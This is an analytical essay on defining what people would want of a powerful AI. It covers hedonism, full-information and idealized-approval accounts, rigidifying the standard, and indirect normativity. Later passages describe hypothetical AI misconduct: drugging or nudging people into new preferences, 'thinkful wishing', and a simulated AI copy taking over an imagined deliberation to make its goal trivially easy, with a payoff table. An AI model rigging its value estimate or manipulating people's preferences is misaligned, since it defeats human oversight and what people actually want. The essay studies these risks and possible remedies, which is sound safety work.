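Hedonists think that only the quality of someone's experience can make his life better or worse. On this view the betrayals did the businessman no harm, because he felt loved until the day he died. Hedonists can also explain why the story disturbs people. Betrayal usually leads to coldness, suspicion or discovery, so people learn to dread it, and they still dread it when told that nobody will find out. Byrnes's giant spider frightens people in much the same way, even though they know its box is sealed.

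People who reject hedonism can find part of this view attractive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and wanting very much for the stranger to recover. The stranger later recovers, but the two never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. The recovery is what Parfit wanted, but it is hard to believe that it makes his life go better.

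Kagan himself had raised a related doubt in *Me and My Life* (1994). He suggested that anything that benefits or harms a person must change his body or mind, which a secret betrayal across town does not do. Perhaps the businessman's life went worse than he thought without leaving him any worse off.

These arguments are about what is good for a person, but idealised approval depends on what the person would want, which can be different. Suppose a mother must choose between two futures and will then forget the choice. In one, her daughter thrives but the mother believes her daughter is miserable, and in the other, the daughter is miserable but the mother believes she is thriving. Many parents would choose the first, even though it would give them years of grief. A hedonist can say that such a mother sacrifices her own good for her daughter's, but he can hardly deny that her wish is about her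 daughter.

The hedonist's best reply is that better-informed people would agree with him. If he is right, idealised approval would allow the machine to build experience machines. Yudkowsky accepts consequences of this kind because he treats any sound moral argument as one that people would discover under the extrapolation. His design turns the philosophical dispute into a prediction about what people would conclude. The programmers therefore don't have to settle the dispute themselves, but they also cannot promise that the machine will never deliver a fake.

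### What makes a person better informed?

Philosophers had worked on definitions like these long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. *Moral Realism*, from the same year, describes Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach. Lonnie longs for milk, which would make him feel worse because he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

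It matters that the informed Lonnie is choosing for the real one. Michael Smith, who defines the desirable as what people would want if they were fully rational, borrows Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just lost badly. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake hands, but the real player is so angry that he would hit his opponent with the racquet if he got that close. His rational self would therefore advise him to leave the court, even though the rational self would have stayed.

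David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), required less than complete information. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it, meaning to want to want it, after imagining it as fully as possible. Smith expected all fully rational people to converge on the same desires. Lewis was much less confident of this, and Yudkowsky allowed for the possibility that people wouldn't converge by having the machine act only where their wishes cohere.

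Full information may be impossible even in principle. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel points out that choosing between lives requires knowing what each is like from the inside. Part of what it is like to grow up in an Amish community may be not knowing the alternatives, so someone who has sampled ten other lives can't experience it as its members do. He could live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, but he would still have to compare lives he had experienced from conflicting points of view. Sobel also worries that an idealised self who had known much richer lives might see the actual self as we see someone with severe brain damage, and think the actual self would be better off dead.

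Connie Rosati objects in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that so much knowledge would produce a different person. What people learn from an experience depends on their character, and learning changes that character. Someone who had absorbed everything might be so unlike her earlier self that the earlier self would have no particular reason to accept her advice.

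Christiano's H is open to this objection too. In the discussion of his proposal, he admitted that if he found himself in an obviously hypothetical situation, he would change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. A commenter worried that if people's real values are largely selfish, the simulated humans would have the machine serve them instead of biological humans. Such simulated humans would choose badly for the real world despite knowing everything about it.

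Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person whose wish it is. Fred needs to learn only one fact to agree that he wants box B. If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI, he would need years of education before he could specify the code for one, and he might not recognise the person he would become. Yudkowsky thinks people who want to help a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people are too unreliable and too fond of interfering. He allows AI to go further, with different precautions.

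People would have to change very little to judge an ordinary substitution. The owner of the empty wall has to learn only that there is no insulation behind the plaster, which would leave him much the same person. Sobel's and Rosati's objections therefore barely weaken idealised approval as an answer to such substitutions. They matter when an AI has to estimate what humankind would want after an enormous amount of further growth.

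*On the limits of idealized values* accepts that a person can be mistaken about how to get what he already values, and that he can choose how much to trust a hypothetical, better-informed version of himself. But it questions whether idealisation by itself provides a privileged standard that he must accept, at least without strong assumptions about where the process would lead.

### Tying the standard to people as they are now

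A machine that cannot fool the informed judges might still be able to, in effect, replace them by changing their preferences. For example, if a town wants its polluted river cleaned, a machine could leave the river polluted and give the residents a drug that makes them prefer brown water. They might still prefer it even when they know all about the pollution and the drug. A chatbot does a less thorough version of this when it changes its users' attitudes.

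Suppose a world's score is the rating people would give it if they were fully informed. The drug can raise that score if each world's own inhabitants rate it, but not if present people rate every world, as in Hibbard's later design. Philosophers call this second approach rigidifying, because the standard stays fixed while the worlds vary.

Arbital defends this account of rightness with a thought experiment about a pill that makes people think it right to murder 12-year-olds. A person should not reason that the murders will be fine because he will approve of them after taking the pill. If there are six apples on a table, a drug could make someone believe there are seven, or make his brain stop counting and do something else, but there would still be six. Similarly, on this account, the pill would make the person follow some other standard without changing what is right.

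*By Which It May Be Judged*, an essay that treats fairness in this way, resists the comparison with rigid designation. It argues that people who care about fairness care about a particular logical standard, whatever word they use for it. An engineer can accept either description, since under both, the machine should keep using the present standard when it considers changing people.

Lewis thought that rigidifying makes the deeper worry harder to express but doesn't remove it. Suppose some people, after full reflection, valued seasickness and petty sleaze. If "value" means what we would actually value, we can truthfully say that these things are worthless even in their world. But those people can define the word by their own attitudes and truthfully say the same about everything we care about.

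A rigid standard protects only against changes made after it is fixed, so in practice the date when it is fixed matters a great deal. If chatbots have already shifted people's attitudes by then, the machine will protect the shifted attitudes.

Rigidifying can also preserve errors, though less so than if the machine used people's present opinions unchanged. Extrapolation considers what people would think after hearing new facts and arguments, which might persuade a slaveholder of 1800 to give up his views. But moral views also change when people grow up among different neighbours and live under different laws. The clause about having "grown up farther together" is meant to capture this, but it makes the extrapolation much harder to carry out and the extrapolated people less like anyone alive.

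Yudkowsky wanted to go further and change the rules now if people would predictably protest strongly later. This brings back some of the danger, because a machine that shapes the future also influences who will be there to protest. He saw a related difficulty, which was that the extrapolation had to examine a future on which its own result would be one of the main influences. In 2004 he was still looking for an order of calculation that wasn't circular.

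### Estimating a verdict that nobody has given

The informed judge is hypothetical, so the machine has to estimate what he would say. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies to an older form of this problem, which is how finite people could know the reactions of an omniscient observer. He argues that they often can, and that many other moral theories raise the same concerns. That seems right for easy cases, such as predicting that a better-informed Fred would ask for box B.

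Christiano made a similar argument. People can't compute U, but they can guess that torturing people would lower it, and a machine that reasons as well as they do should be able to guess this too. A commenter objected that the definition could instead use a cryptographic hash of the brain scans, a short code calculated from them that nobody can feasibly reverse, and tell the machine to begin by searching for the scans that produce it. In theory, this definition still picks out the same person and the same U. People who know whose scans they were can still say that torture is probably bad, but a machine that has only the code and can't break it can't deduce this.

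The objection shows that a definition can be exact and still give a machine no guidance. Real scans contain more than a code does, but the commenter doubted that an early machine would have the computing power to turn them into a usable model of a person. Christiano answered that the machine could watch people or ask them. It would then depend on ordinary people's words and behaviour, the same evidence that deception and substitution exploit. As with the bridge labels, the machine could not use any number of their judgments to distinguish what they would want if they knew about the deception from what they say when they don't.

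Petersen discusses Bostrom's example of a machine that must realise whatever values someone has written down and sealed in an envelope. The machine's goal stays the same while its beliefs about what the goal is change. It might give one possible goal a probability of 3% and another 17%, and act on the weighted average of all the possibilities. It has good reason to be careful early on, because harming people would probably violate whatever is in the envelope.

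But it may also come under pressure to believe that the envelope contains something easy to achieve. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. A thinkful wisher adjusts his desires to fit the facts, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A machine could do the same when it revises its estimate of what people want. Everitt and Hutter designed a restriction on an agent's beliefs to prevent this, but Petersen shares their concern that the restriction may not work generally.

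Petersen himself suggests giving the machine many simple signals at once. A machine that relied on smiles alone could end up making molecular smileys, but one that weighed smiles together with laughter, what people report, brain scans and an absence of coercion might look for their usual common cause. A fake would then have to reproduce every signal, which could easily be harder than producing the real thing. Petersen says only that this may work. Nobody knows the right mixture of signals, and the makers of a superintelligence might not get a second attempt.

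A person could also check the machine's estimate before it acts. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", someone broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He saw a serious difficulty with this, because even a very good future would contain things that horrify people today, just as interracial marriage would have horrified most Americans in 1800, including many abolitionists.

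The check would also reintroduce an ordinary judge with limited evidence. Suppose the extrapolation is right 90% of the time, and the Last Judge wrongly rejects 40% of the good futures and wrongly passes 30% of the bad ones. He then passes a good future in 54% of all cases and a bad one in 3%, so his approval raises the chance that the future is good from 90% to about 95%. But he also vetoes a good future in 36% of all cases. If the bad futures are bad in ways he can't see, he passes them as often as the good ones, and his approval leaves the chance at 90%.

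### Influencing the imagined deliberation

An AI may also be able to manipulate the estimate of what better-informed people would approve of. Demski described a case in which an AI tries to do what an ideal society would decide after deliberating under the best conditions. The AI can't simulate the society, so it reasons about what the society would conclude. The society might work out that it is a thought experiment whose decisions govern a real world. It might then simulate that world to understand it better, and the simulation would contain an exact copy of the AI. If the copy could break out of the simulation, it could take over the deliberation and make the society demand something trivially easy.

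The copy runs the same program as the real AI, so the two make the same choice. When the AI decides what to do, it in effect also decides what happens in the imagined society.

To see how this affects the AI's incentives, suppose it gives a 90% chance to a verdict in favour of human flourishing and a 10% chance to one in favour of piling up stones. It can achieve 6 points' worth of flourishing if that is the verdict, and a perfect pile of stones is worth 10 points if the verdict is stones. If the copy takes over, the verdict will certainly be stones.

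| Plan | Counting its influence on the verdict | Ignoring that influence |
|---|---|---|
| Promote flourishing | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 |
| Take over the deliberation and pile up stones | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |

The second column shows Demski's remedy. The AI should act as if its actions affected only the real world, and not its estimate of its own goal. He likens this to causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its action causes and ignores what is merely correlated with it. The society could then build as many copies of the AI as it liked.

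Commenters had raised the same problem under Christiano's announcement in 2012. One asked whether the machine could steer the hypothetical human towards a definition that was easy to satisfy. Another replied that the deliberation should be sealed, so that it took no input and never ran the outside machine. This would help, but H needs to simulate the machine to see how well it is behaving, so sealing the deliberation would make it hard to score anything. Demski's remedy doesn't depend on what the deliberators do, which he considered an advantage.

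The rule may forbid too much if the machine applies it literally, because interviewing people also changes the machine's estimate of what they want. For example, a machine might consider two goals equally likely and get 10 points for serving the right one and none for serving the wrong one. If it acts at once, it can expect 5 points. If it gives up 1 point for an interview that settles the question, it can expect 9. A machine that ignored the interview's effect on its estimate would value this plan at 5 − 1 = 4, so it would never choose to interview people.

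A better rule would let the machine learn about the verdict but not influence it. One test is whether the machine's estimate stays the same on average, across everything it might find out. The interview passes, because half the time the probability of the first goal rises from 50% to 100% and half the time it falls to zero. Taking over the deliberation fails, because it raises the probability of stones from 10% to 100% every time. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process that meets a condition of this kind "unriggable". The machine still has to predict the effects of its actions correctly, including its effects on a society that exists only in its reasoning.

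The remedy also doesn't prevent interference by anyone else. *An argument against indirect normativity* reports an objection to Christiano's proposal involving blackmail, which he agreed was serious, but doesn't disclose the details. According to one reply, blackmail could threaten any AI that reasons in certain ways, whatever its goal. The deliberators might also give in to threats, or build a quite different machine that takes them over. In the stones example, a pile of stones has the higher expected value once the AI thinks the verdict is more than 37.5% likely to be stones. If another machine had captured the deliberation, an AI that followed Demski's rule perfectly could estimate the verdict correctly and start piling up stones.
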